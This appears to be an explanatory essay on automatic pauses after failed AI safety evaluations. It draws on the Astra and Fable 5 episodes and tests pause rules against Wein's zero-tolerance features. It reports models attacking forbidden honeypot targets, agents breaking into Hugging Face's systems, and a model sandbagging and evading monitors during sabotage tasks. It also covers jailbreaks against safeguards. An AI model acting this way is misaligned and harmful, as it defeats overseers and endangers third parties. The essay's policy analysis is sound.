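# Automatic Pauses After Failed AI Safety Evaluations, Tested Against Wein's Six Features of Zero Tolerance

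## Failed AI safety evaluations and what can follow from them

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, behaves dangerously, or has safeguards that work. Developers run most of these tests on their own models, while government institutes and independent testing organisations run others. Since late 2023, companies and governments have tried to set out in writing, ahead of time, what should happen to a model after a bad result. Under some rules and proposals, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or switch it off. These rules and proposals differ in how much choice they leave to people once the result is known, and the philosopher Sheldon Wein's list of six features of zero-tolerance policies offers a way to measure that difference.

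In early August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased model called Astra. A few days of internal tests and expert assessments pointed to a large advance in cyberattack ability, and on the night of August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out what it calls Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach that level in two ways. It can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal. OpenAI stopped the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but continued testing. It announced on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level and released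 it on September 3.

OpenAI says the release followed the company's own policy. How that is possible depends on what it means to "fail" an AI safety evaluation, which varies with the kind of test.

### What counts as failing

A model fails a safety evaluation when its result falls on the wrong side of a threshold set before the test. In an ability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do something dangerous, it fails by scoring too high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of problems in which a model must write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that Astra had seen the answers during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,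 and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control.

The expert-led work matters because easy tests can't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that most evaluations at the time used tasks much easier than anything that would cause a catastrophe. A model that does badly on them is probably far from dangerous, but a model that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", which are the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passes a limit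 eval might still be unable to do real damage outside the laboratory, but there would be no practical way to find out, and Karnofsky thought developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it could.

Behaviour evaluations measure what a model does when it has a choice. Earlier in 2026, AI agents working through a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built "honeypots" around the hardest tasks from that test. In these simulated settings, a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, so the figures describe the models' inclinations rather than the behaviour customers would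 see.

A second behaviour test examines what the model does after an automatic reviewer rejects something it tried to do. The model may stop or look for a safer way. If it retries a similar command or exploits a poor configuration to get past the reviewer, OpenAI counts the run as a failure. This is failure in the everyday sense that the model did something it should not have done, regardless of how capable it is.

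Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model's abilities. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) and account monitoring, so this figure does not measure how often attackers would obtain harmful help. OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum acceptable refusal rate, so it is also hard to call the result a pass.

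Many published results compare a model with its predecessor but set no threshold for failure. One such comparison, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), showed a change for the worse. The overview, released with the model, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told it to, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it could sometimes evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that it took the trend seriously and would keep investigating. The result was bad news, but it was not a failed evaluation because OpenAI named no level of evasion that would have delayed the release.

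Safety evaluations now cover a wide range of topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document for the released model, has separate chapters on robustness, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), monitorability and preparedness for severe risks, and it includes outside alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A rule triggered by "failing a safety evaluation" could therefore apply to very different events, some alarming and some routine.

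### Why a dangerous ability is not yet a failure

OpenAI could release a model that had crossed its capability threshold because crossing it does not by itself forbid release. Karnofsky describes the usual form of such rules, the if-then commitment, under which protections Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company tested Astra, has this form. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at its High level of capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it must also contain the risks during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Astra's score therefore required protections, and the model would have failed in the full sense only if those protections had been inadequate.

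Earlier in the year, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made three different release decisions for models of roughly the same ability, depending on their safeguards and who would have access. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and judged the model too good at finding security flaws for general release. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a research nonprofit, reports that Anthropic described the two models as similar in capability, with the difference being Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations.

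This arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that got Fable to give cyber help it was supposed to refuse. The US government then ordered restrictions on the model, reportedly because of that finding. Anthropic disagreed with the order, saying that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety objected that Anthropic had itself decided the unprotected version was too risky to release, so if the protections were easy to bypass, the public version might carry much of the same risk. Both points can be true, because safeguards can be more effective than those of any earlier model and still be too weak for a particular ability.

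### From a second test to a shutdown

The lightest response to a failed evaluation is to retest the model, as with OpenAI's fresh set of V8 problems. Retesting has few drawbacks if the model stays at its current stage in the meantime.

The next response is to add safeguards. For Astra, these included new refusal training, tighter isolation of the computers running the model, and monitoring of its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

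A restriction limits who may use a model or what it may do. OpenAI released Astra widely but at first kept its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

There are also two kinds of stop, holds and pauses. A hold is a short, reversible stop on training, internal use or release while someone checks a result. A pause is longer and lasts until stated conditions are met. Companies use the words more loosely. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. This was a pause in the sense used here because it had a stated condition, and it followed a safeguards failure.

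Pauses in training apply earlier, to models that are still being developed. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, rather than to a test score, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

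Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Press reports differ on what the company delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to a model's public release, while Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a six-week delay to training. Amodei's statement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supports the second account. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. A developer can therefore pause without a failed evaluation, and such cases are weak evidence about what a failed one would lead to.

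The most severe consequence is a shutdown, in which a model already in use is switched off. Fable 5 came close to being a pure example. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using it, including those who worked for Anthropic inside the United States. The directive was formally a restriction, but Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending Fable for every customer.

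*AI #173*, by thezvi, reported that the government would allow Fable's return only if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The blogger thought this impossible because a model that can write secure code has much of the skill needed to attack insecure code, so Anthropic could only stop blocking such requests or remove much of the model's ability to program. Anthropic instead worked with regulators on a new classifier to block attempts at exploitation, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The stop, the heaviest consequence, thus ended after Anthropic added a safeguard, one of the lightest. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, dates the first restored access to July 1, nearly three weeks after the directive.

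A developer can take all of these steps, at least while it alone holds the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy. An outside evaluator can retest a model and report the results, but it normally has no authority over another organization's release. Anthropic has given evaluators more access than most developers have. Staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have what the company calls "employee-like access" to its models. This makes a failure harder to overlook, but it does not by itself give the evaluator the power to block a release.

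Regulators' legal powers vary a great deal. The Commerce Department could act against Fable because export control law already gave it authority over sensitive technology. An executive order issued the week before Fable's release only asked companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as relying on companies to design and disclose their own risk practices while empowering public bodies to check their claims. Courts can act only when someone brings a case. A judge who finds legal grounds may then issue an injunction, an order to stop or undo something, which could in principle impose anything from a restriction to a shutdown.

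### Automatic effects, duties and powers

A trigger is the written condition that sets off a consequence. The consequence may follow without anyone acting, or it may depend on a person who is either required or allowed to act. People debating "automatic" pauses often conflate these three cases.

OpenAI's monitor for Astra is a trigger that acts automatically. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions while it works and stop activity that looks unauthorised. For customers who reach the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, the task ends. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company may instead ask the user to review the action before the model continues. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to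 cybersecurity. These stops apply to single tasks and do not withdraw the model.

OpenAI uses an internal trigger that obliges people to act. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Only the alarm is automatic, so the activity continues if nobody pauses it. By contrast, OpenAI's "blocking" alignment evaluation keeps Astra-class models out of internal use until they pass.

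The Preparedness Framework also creates a duty, but a looser one. It commits OpenAI to minimising the risks sufficiently, and people decide what is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Two people could read the same test results in good faith and disagree about whether OpenAI had met its duty.

The Fable directive was discretionary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter doesn't suggest that any written rule required the government to act on a reported jailbreak. Officials could have waited, asked for more tests or done nothing, and the newsletter describes the order as the administration's first against access to a company's model. Anthropic also used discretion, over its own work, when it postponed pretraining.

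Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. His proposals for legislation do not all make a pause mandatory. In an earlier essay, he argued that frontier models should be tested like aircraft and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. A legislature could implement this through a licence that lapses when a model fails a test, an order that an agency must issue, or an order that it may issue. In November, CyberScoop reports, he suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre for AI standards determine when a pause is warranted, which would leave the timing to officials' judgment.

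## Wein's six features of a zero-tolerance policy

In October 1999, the school district of Tustin, California, changed one word in its drug and alcohol rules so that administrators could still expel a student for a first offence but no longer had to. *Decatur Furor Sparks Wider Policy Debate* (Johnston, 1999) described the change as a softening of the district's zero-tolerance policy.

A zero-tolerance policy imposes a set penalty for every violation and leaves its enforcers no choice. Sheldon Wein, a philosopher at Saint Mary's University in Canada, identified six features of such policies in *Exploring the virtues of zero tolerance arguments*, a paper for a 2013 conference on argumentation. The definitions here come from an encyclopedia's summary of the paper. Wein was writing about social policy, with school drug rules as an example. No published work appears to apply the list to AI, so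 its application to failed safety evaluations is original analysis.

### The six features in one school drug rule

Suppose a school rule requires the principal to expel, for at least a year, any student who brings a drug onto school grounds. Whether this is a clear case of zero tolerance depends on how the school applies the rule.

Full enforcement means identifying everyone against whom there is adequate evidence of a violation. A teacher who sees a student take a pill must report it, even if the teacher thinks well of the student. The feature does not obviously require anyone to look for evidence, so a school could satisfy it without ever searching a bag.

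In criminal law, prosecutorial discretion is the power to leave a case alone even when the evidence looks good. A school without it must take up every plausible accusation and decide whether the student broke the rule. Prosecutors rarely work like this. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) calls full enforcement a "seductive illusion" that dominated thinking about prosecutors and police for much of the twentieth century. According to the article, prosecutors predictably leave many laws unenforced in some situations and enforce them vigorously in others. *Zero Tolerance Part of a Trend*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US research organisation, defends this power. It discusses a law on weapons in schools that would also cover a construction worker with a screwdriver, and argues that when a legislature drafts a law that badly, the good sense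 of prosecutors is the last protection for innocent people.

Strict construction means that nobody may read the rule narrowly to exempt a case. The principal can't decide that "drug" means only illegal drugs in order to spare a student with a headache tablet. In practice, unclear wording often lets officials keep the discretion that a rule was supposed to remove. *Zero Tolerance*, an interview study of how schools carried out such policies, found that officials interpreted "unlawful possession of drugs" in various ways, which encouraged them to use some discretion.

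Wein uses "strict construction" to mean something close to the opposite of what lawyers usually mean by it. Lawyers who construe a criminal law strictly read it narrowly, so that the accused gets the benefit of any doubt about its meaning. Wein's use is closer to the language of US drug policy in the 1980s. A reference entry, also called *Zero Tolerance*, describes the policy that federal agencies applied at all US points of entry from 1988 as "strict interpretation and enforcement of existing laws".

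Strict liability means that no excuse or justification counts. The principal must expel a student whose excuse is that he borrowed a coat without knowing there were pills in the pocket, and also one whose justification is that he took the pills away from a friend in danger of swallowing them. This legal term can also be misleading, at least in Canada, where a person accused of a strict-liability offence can normally escape conviction by showing reasonable care. *Absolute Liability Offences* explains that Canadian courts use "absolute liability", which is closer to what Wein describes, for offences that punish even people who acted reasonably and with due diligence.

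This feature draws the strongest moral objections. The Heritage Foundation, in *Zero Tolerance for "Zero Tolerance"*, complains that such policies ignore the difference between wrongful and innocent intent. It cites US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that requiring intention before treating an injury as a crime was "no provincial or transient notion". The Foundation concedes that looking only at the act may be more efficient and leave less room for arbitrary enforcement.

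Mandatory punishment means that a set minimum penalty always follows a violation. The principal may expel a student for longer than a year but not for less. Tustin gave up this feature when it replaced "must" with "may".

Finally, the minimum penalty must be harsh for the kind of violation. A year's expulsion is harsh for a single headache tablet. A compulsory phone call to the student's parents would be just as automatic but not harsh, and people disagree about whether a rule that required one would be zero tolerance. The Ontario Human Rights Commission would count it, because it requires only that the consequence be absolutely inevitable. EBSCO's *Zero-Tolerance Policies in Schools* quotes an American Psychological Association task force's definition, under which the predetermined consequences are "most often severe and punitive". On that definition, harshness is typical of zero tolerance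 but not essential.

### How many features a policy needs

Wein presents the six features as the "focal meaning" of zero tolerance, the central case people have in mind when they use the term. A policy that clearly meets all six is a zero-tolerance policy. One that meets fewer may still count, and Wein sets no minimum.

Some of the six features matter more to the definition than others. In the book chapter *Intolerance and the Zero Tolerance Fallacy*, Wein (2013) defines a zero-tolerance policy as one that automatically punishes any violation of a rule. Enforcers have no discretion over which observed violations to report, and nobody may reduce the punishment to fit the circumstances. Wein describes strict liability as almost universal but not essential, and a severe penalty as only usual. By this standard, Tustin gave up a central feature, automatic punishment, when it made expulsion optional.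 A school that replaced automatic expulsion with an automatic phone call would have given up only the severe penalty, which is less important.

Knowing which features a policy lacks is therefore more useful than a score such as four out of six, because most features, when missing, give somebody a particular power. Without strict construction, whoever interprets the rule can decide that it doesn't cover a case, and without mandatory punishment, whoever sets the penalty can choose not to impose one.

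### The zero tolerance fallacy

Wein thinks that officials often adopt zero tolerance because they need to look as if they are doing something. A simple rule with a stiff penalty gives that impression. The argument for the rule usually leaves out a premise, and when Wein fills it in, it runs roughly as follows for the school:

1. Students are bringing drugs to school, which we do not want.
2. Zero tolerance is the best way to reduce or eliminate this behaviour.
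3. We have adopted a zero-tolerance policy.
4. Therefore, we are doing the best we can to reduce or eliminate it.

People tend to leave the second premise unstated, and according to Wein it almost always lacks support. Someone commits the zero tolerance fallacy by advocating or imposing a zero-tolerance policy without evidence that it will best reduce the behaviour it targets. Wein regards whether it will do so as an empirical question that depends on the circumstances, and allows that zero tolerance is sometimes the right choice.

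A school that has evidence can answer the charge fairly easily, without sophisticated statistics. It may be enough for the school to say that it has looked at or tried other options and none seems to work as well. Wein also allows for a defender who has a compelling reason to think that data are unlikely to be available. Evidence of effectiveness would not settle a disagreement with someone who thinks students should be free to carry headache tablets, because that person objects to the policy's aim.

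In a footnote, Wein admits to being unsure about cases in which nobody can obtain the evidence because it concerns the distant past or collecting it would violate people's privacy. Rules for very dangerous AI models raise a similar problem. The most direct way to find out which rule best prevents catastrophes would be to count how many occur under each, but nobody wants to collect that evidence. Supporters of automatic pauses can still work toward Wein's more modest standard by comparing the alternatives using smaller incidents and the experience of other industries.

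Marcin Lewiński, a philosopher of argumentation, doubted that the reasoning was a fallacy at all. In a published commentary on the conference paper, Lewiński (2013) rewrote it as an ordinary argument from ends to means: a goal is desirable, a policy is the most cost-effective means to it, and so we should adopt the policy. This argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Its flaw may be that nobody has shown the second premise to be true. Yet Wein's own definition of a fallacy requires an argument that seems valid but is not, and his chapter rejects the looser use of "fallacy" for a false claim.

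Lewiński added a parody in which a school argues, without evidence, that letting off one student in 200 is the most cost-effective way to reduce drug use. The school has apparently committed a "zero-point-five-percent tolerance fallacy". There could be endlessly many such fallacies, one for every policy that someone might recommend without evidence.

The conference archive lists a reply by Wein, *Response to my commentator* (2013), without an abstract. He could answer that the argument is invalid as officials usually give it, without the second premise. But so is every argument with an unstated premise, including good ones. Wein also concedes in the chapter that sound arguments for zero tolerance have the same logical form as the fallacious ones, so the difference between them can't be a matter of form. Lewiński is right about the logic. The parody is less damaging, because few people advocate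 0.5% tolerance and Wein wanted to name only mistakes that are common and harmful.

Catherine Hundleby, who teaches and writes about critical thinking, makes the more general point that the patterns of reasoning people label as fallacies are acceptable in many circumstances. Calling a proposal for automatic pauses a "zero tolerance fallacy" therefore amounts to demanding evidence that the alternatives work less well, and does not refute the proposal. That demand still stands despite Lewiński's criticism. He praised the six features as a list of issues that anyone who supports a zero-tolerance policy should address and justify.

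### Refusing to tolerate something without a fixed penalty

In 2016, Wein described a zero-tolerance policy more broadly, as a plan for dealing with an alleged social problem. Such a policy shows that the people behind it consider the problem serious enough to need firm measures, and that they have a substantial lack of trust in those who would otherwise deal with it by milder means.

In a published commentary on Wein's paper, Derek Allen (2016), a philosopher at the University of Toronto, tested this description against his university's rules on cheating. The university prohibits academic offences unconditionally. An instructor who suspects a student must interview them. If the student denies the offence, the instructor still believes it happened, and the assignment is worth more than 10% of the final grade, the case must go to a central office. That office can impose penalties of varying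 severity, such as a zero for the assignment and a note on the student's transcript, and the student can appeal. The university trusts instructors with a key role, so its rules do not fit Wein's description. Allen thought this counted against the description, because the university does not tolerate cheating at all.

By zero tolerance, people may mean that an institution refuses to ignore any violation or that it refuses to vary the penalty. In Allen's example, Toronto refuses to ignore violations but allows the penalty to vary. It also punishes only students who commit an offence knowingly, so it lacks both strict liability and mandatory punishment in Wein's sense. If rules like these were zero tolerance, so would be almost any criminal law that bans an act outright and lets judges choose the sentence, and the term would no longer be much use for telling policies apart. Common usage among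 educators also seems to favour Wein's definition. Edutopia, an education website, recommends giving teachers a range of consequences for each broken rule and complains that zero tolerance, as schools currently use the term, makes punishments mandatory.

Toronto's rules are still a useful model for AI. A developer could promise to act on every failed evaluation but let its staff choose between a retest, new safeguards, a restriction and a pause.

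### The query list

The 2016 paper, *Biases, Bumps, Nudges, Query lists, and Zero Tolerance Policies*, also offers a remedy for officials who choose zero tolerance too quickly. Wein proposes giving them a query list, a set of questions to answer before they adopt a policy. The appendix contains a draft for school principals considering zero tolerance for drugs.

The first query is what prompts the principal to consider such a policy. The fourth is why the principal wants to tie themselves "to the mast" in future cases, since they would have no discretion over whether to penalise a student who had broken the rule. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Odysseus had a good reason to do this because he knew his judgment would fail when he heard the song, but a principal who expects to judge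 each case well has no such reason.

Allen noticed that the first query treats the decision as open, while the fourth and some later ones seem to assume that the principal has already made it. He suggested rewording the later queries so that a principal and teachers could use the list in a real discussion about whether to adopt the policy. The change would be worth making, because someone who has already decided may use the questions only to find justifications.

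### Six questions about a failed evaluation

Each of Wein's features becomes a question about an AI rule if the failed evaluation counts as the violation and the required response as the punishment.

| Wein's feature | Question about a failed AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Full enforcement | Must someone identify every model for which there is adequate evidence of a failure? |
| No prosecutorial discretion | When a result suggests a failure, must someone decide whether the model has failed? |
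| Strict construction | Does the rule forbid reading the trigger narrowly to let a model through? |
| Strict liability | Does the consequence follow whatever the reason for the failure? |
| Mandatory punishment | Does the rule set a minimum consequence that nobody may waive? |
| Harsh penalty | Is that minimum heavy for the kind of failure? |

A rule that gets six clear yeses is a zero-tolerance rule. A rule can also have some of the features and lack others. For example, a rule would be fully mandatory but not at all harsh if it required a developer to stop work after every failure, with no exceptions, for only two days while engineers check the result.

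Even under strict liability, a zero-tolerance policy allows people to dispute whether a violation happened. OpenAI was checking whether a result was right when it retested Astra on fresh problems. A developer is instead offering an excuse when it accepts that the model failed but asks to continue anyway, perhaps because a competitor has already released something similar.

The school punishes the student who broke the rule, but when an AI model fails an evaluation, the pause mostly burdens the developer and its customers. The failure may also be nobody's fault, since a model can score too high on an ability evaluation even if its developer followed every rule.

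### Punishment and precaution

A pause differs from the penalties Wein had in mind mainly in being a precaution. A school expels a student at least partly for something the student did, whereas a pause is meant to prevent harm until the developer understands or fixes the problem, and it need not blame anyone. It is more like grounding a type of aircraft after an engineer finds a crack in one plane.

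Objections based on desert, the idea that people should get only what they deserve, are therefore much less persuasive against automatic pauses. It is unjust to expel a student who did not know about the pills in a borrowed coat. A developer's innocence is a much weaker reason to release a dangerous model, because good intentions do not make the model safer. So strict liability, the most troubling feature in a school, may be one of the easier features to defend in a rule about pauses.

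Canada's Supreme Court drew a related distinction in a case against the company Wholesale Travel. It said that criminal offences usually condemn past wrongs, while regulatory measures generally aim to prevent future harm by enforcing minimum standards. Regulatory offences still carry penalties, however, and Canadian courts presume that people who took reasonable care have a defence. A law that fined developers for failed evaluations would raise the same question of fault. So would a pause that continued after the danger had passed, because it would then only punish the developer.

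Critics can still object that automatic pauses burden people and are sometimes mistaken. The suspension of Fable 5 burdened customers who had done nothing wrong. Some pauses will also follow false alarms, in which a model fails an evaluation although it is safe enough. A false alarm is mainly a burden, so a regulator can weigh it against the harm that the rule prevents. The regulator might accept many false alarms if each led to a two-day hold, but very few if each delayed a useful model by six months.

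The hidden premise of the zero tolerance fallacy also changes. A school relies largely on deterrence, so its policy works only if students know and care about the penalty. A pause acts directly, because a model that nobody can use can't help an attacker. It is therefore easier to show that a pause reduces danger while it lasts than that expulsion reduces drug use. Supporters of an automatic pause still need evidence that it works better than the alternatives. If Anthropic could have added Fable's new classifier while the model stayed in use, a rule that always required a shutdown would have kept customers from using the model for nearly three weeks, with perhaps little extra safety.

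## The case for consequences fixed in advance

Supporters of automatic pauses have little of the evidence that Wein asks for. In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that all leading AI developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model. They conceded that no empirical evidence yet supported the idea and that its benefits rested mainly on "abstract plausibility considerations". The case for fixing consequences in advance is therefore mostly an argument about incentives. A developer with a powerful new model and a bad test result has strong reasons to carry on anyway, so the consequences should be fixed before the result arrives.

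### Coordinated pausing

Under the scheme, developers or outside auditors first test each frontier model (one near or beyond the most capable in existence) for abilities such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.

If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, delays any planned training runs, and does not deploy it. During the pause, the developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research. Since nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, developers who joined the scheme would have to give up open releases of frontier models.

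When other developers learn of the failure from the model's developer, a public announcement or an auditor, they also pause development and deployment of similar models. Alaga and Schuett reason that similar models will probably develop similar abilities, so the danger remains if competitors continue. A company whose own models have passed every test may therefore have to pause because a rival's model failed. How often this would happen depends on what "similar" means, which the proposal doesn't define. Possible measures of similarity are architecture, size, training data and computing power.

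During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it against theft and works out why it failed. The developer then tries to make the model safer and adds controls, such as releasing it in stages. A third party should probably oversee the investigation.

Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that started the pause. The model might then have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. Although the pause starts automatically, Alaga and Schuett do not think a formula can settle when it should end, and they expect that whoever decides "will likely need discretion".

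Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing, but they publish their test results and face public pressure to stop. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract, monitor one another and pay penalties for breaking it. Developers could instead all hire the same auditor, who would test their models, tell the other developers about a failure and decide when work may resume. Or a law could require the tests and pauses, with a regulator in charge. Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, although it is the easiest to start. They consider the shared auditor close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is achievable. Eventually they want a legal requirement, because only that version gives a democratically legitimate body a part in the decision.

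Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, and US courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Developers could reduce the risk by making separate commitments without discussing them with each other, or by letting an auditor pass on news of a failure. Governments could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries.

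The practical obstacles are at least as serious. A developer could break its contract and pay the penalty, train its models to pass the tests, or deploy a different version from the one the auditor saw. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, so capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended. Alaga and Schuett were still cautiously optimistic. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

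### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's version makes a pause easier to avoid. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, he works through one commitment in detail. Its trigger, or "tripwire", is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

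A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it. One that has prepared its protections in time does not have to pause.

This gives companies a reason to work on protections early, and Karnofsky thinks it also makes the commitment easier to accept. People who expect dangerous models soon can support it because they expect it to require action soon, while people who think such models are far off can support it because they expect it to require little beyond some testing.

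He wants regulation to replace voluntary promises, which he does not expect to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. If-then commitments have since become a key part of companies' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies lacked clear, binding commitments to halt development.

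Supporters of "retroactive" if-then commitments start from promises that nobody made but a careful person would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI model showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have now done these things or come close, they argue, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on protections and the companies have put them in place. In their view, a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if it is unclear whether it met the promise's exact condition.

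The argument is a useful check on people who keep moving the threshold as models approach it. But anyone who drafts a retroactive 2020 commitment today already knows which models will trigger it. That removes the main advantage of an ordinary if-then commitment, which is that people choose the threshold before they know the result.

### Why the promise has to come first

Suppose a model has failed an evaluation and releasing it now carries a one-in-ten chance of harm costing 200. The expected harm is 0.1 × 200 = 20, while waiting until the model is safe costs 10. Waiting is therefore better for society as a whole.

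The developer's expected losses are different. If it would bear only a quarter of the harm but the whole loss from delay, it expects to lose 5 by releasing the model and 10 by waiting. It therefore releases the model, unless a rule made beforehand removes that choice.

Setting the rule before the test is not enough by itself, however. The developer could do the same calculation then and see that the rule will leave it 5 worse off each time a model fails. A purely self-interested company would accept such a rule only if a regulator imposed it or if it got something in return. A contractual penalty would have to exceed 5, or the company would do better to break the promise and pay.

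Timing matters more when the company's judgment is likely to get worse. Before the test, its managers might honestly put the chance of harm at one in ten. Once they have a finished model and a launch date, they may persuade themselves that it is one in fifty. The expected harm then falls to 4, and release looks like the right choice even for society. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that limits set in advance help prevent motivated reasoning about acceptable risk and help ensure that companies act on their estimates. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

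Koessler and colleagues explain in the same paper that AI developers can't simply copy the aviation rule, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low ones. They therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Their reasoning favours triggers like Karnofsky's, because managers who want to release a model can more easily adjust a probability estimate in their favour than a test score, although they can still argue about what the score means.

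Competition gives developers another reason to commit. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that limiting one's own options can be an advantage, and adds that others must believe the limit will hold. In the example, suppose 6 of the 10 that the developer loses by waiting is business that would go to competitors. If the competitors are certain to wait too, the developer loses only 4 by waiting. That is less than the 5 it expects to lose by releasing, so it now prefers to wait.

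Some experimental evidence suggests that this fear of losing ground matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. A laboratory game is very different from a real company's decisions, but it isolates the pressure that coordinated pausing is meant to relieve.

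*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safety level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can gain by abandoning alone) is racing. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms slow down to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, both are possible. The model does not include public commitments, but they might be most useful at these intermediate levels, because each firm's best choice there depends on what it expects the other to do.

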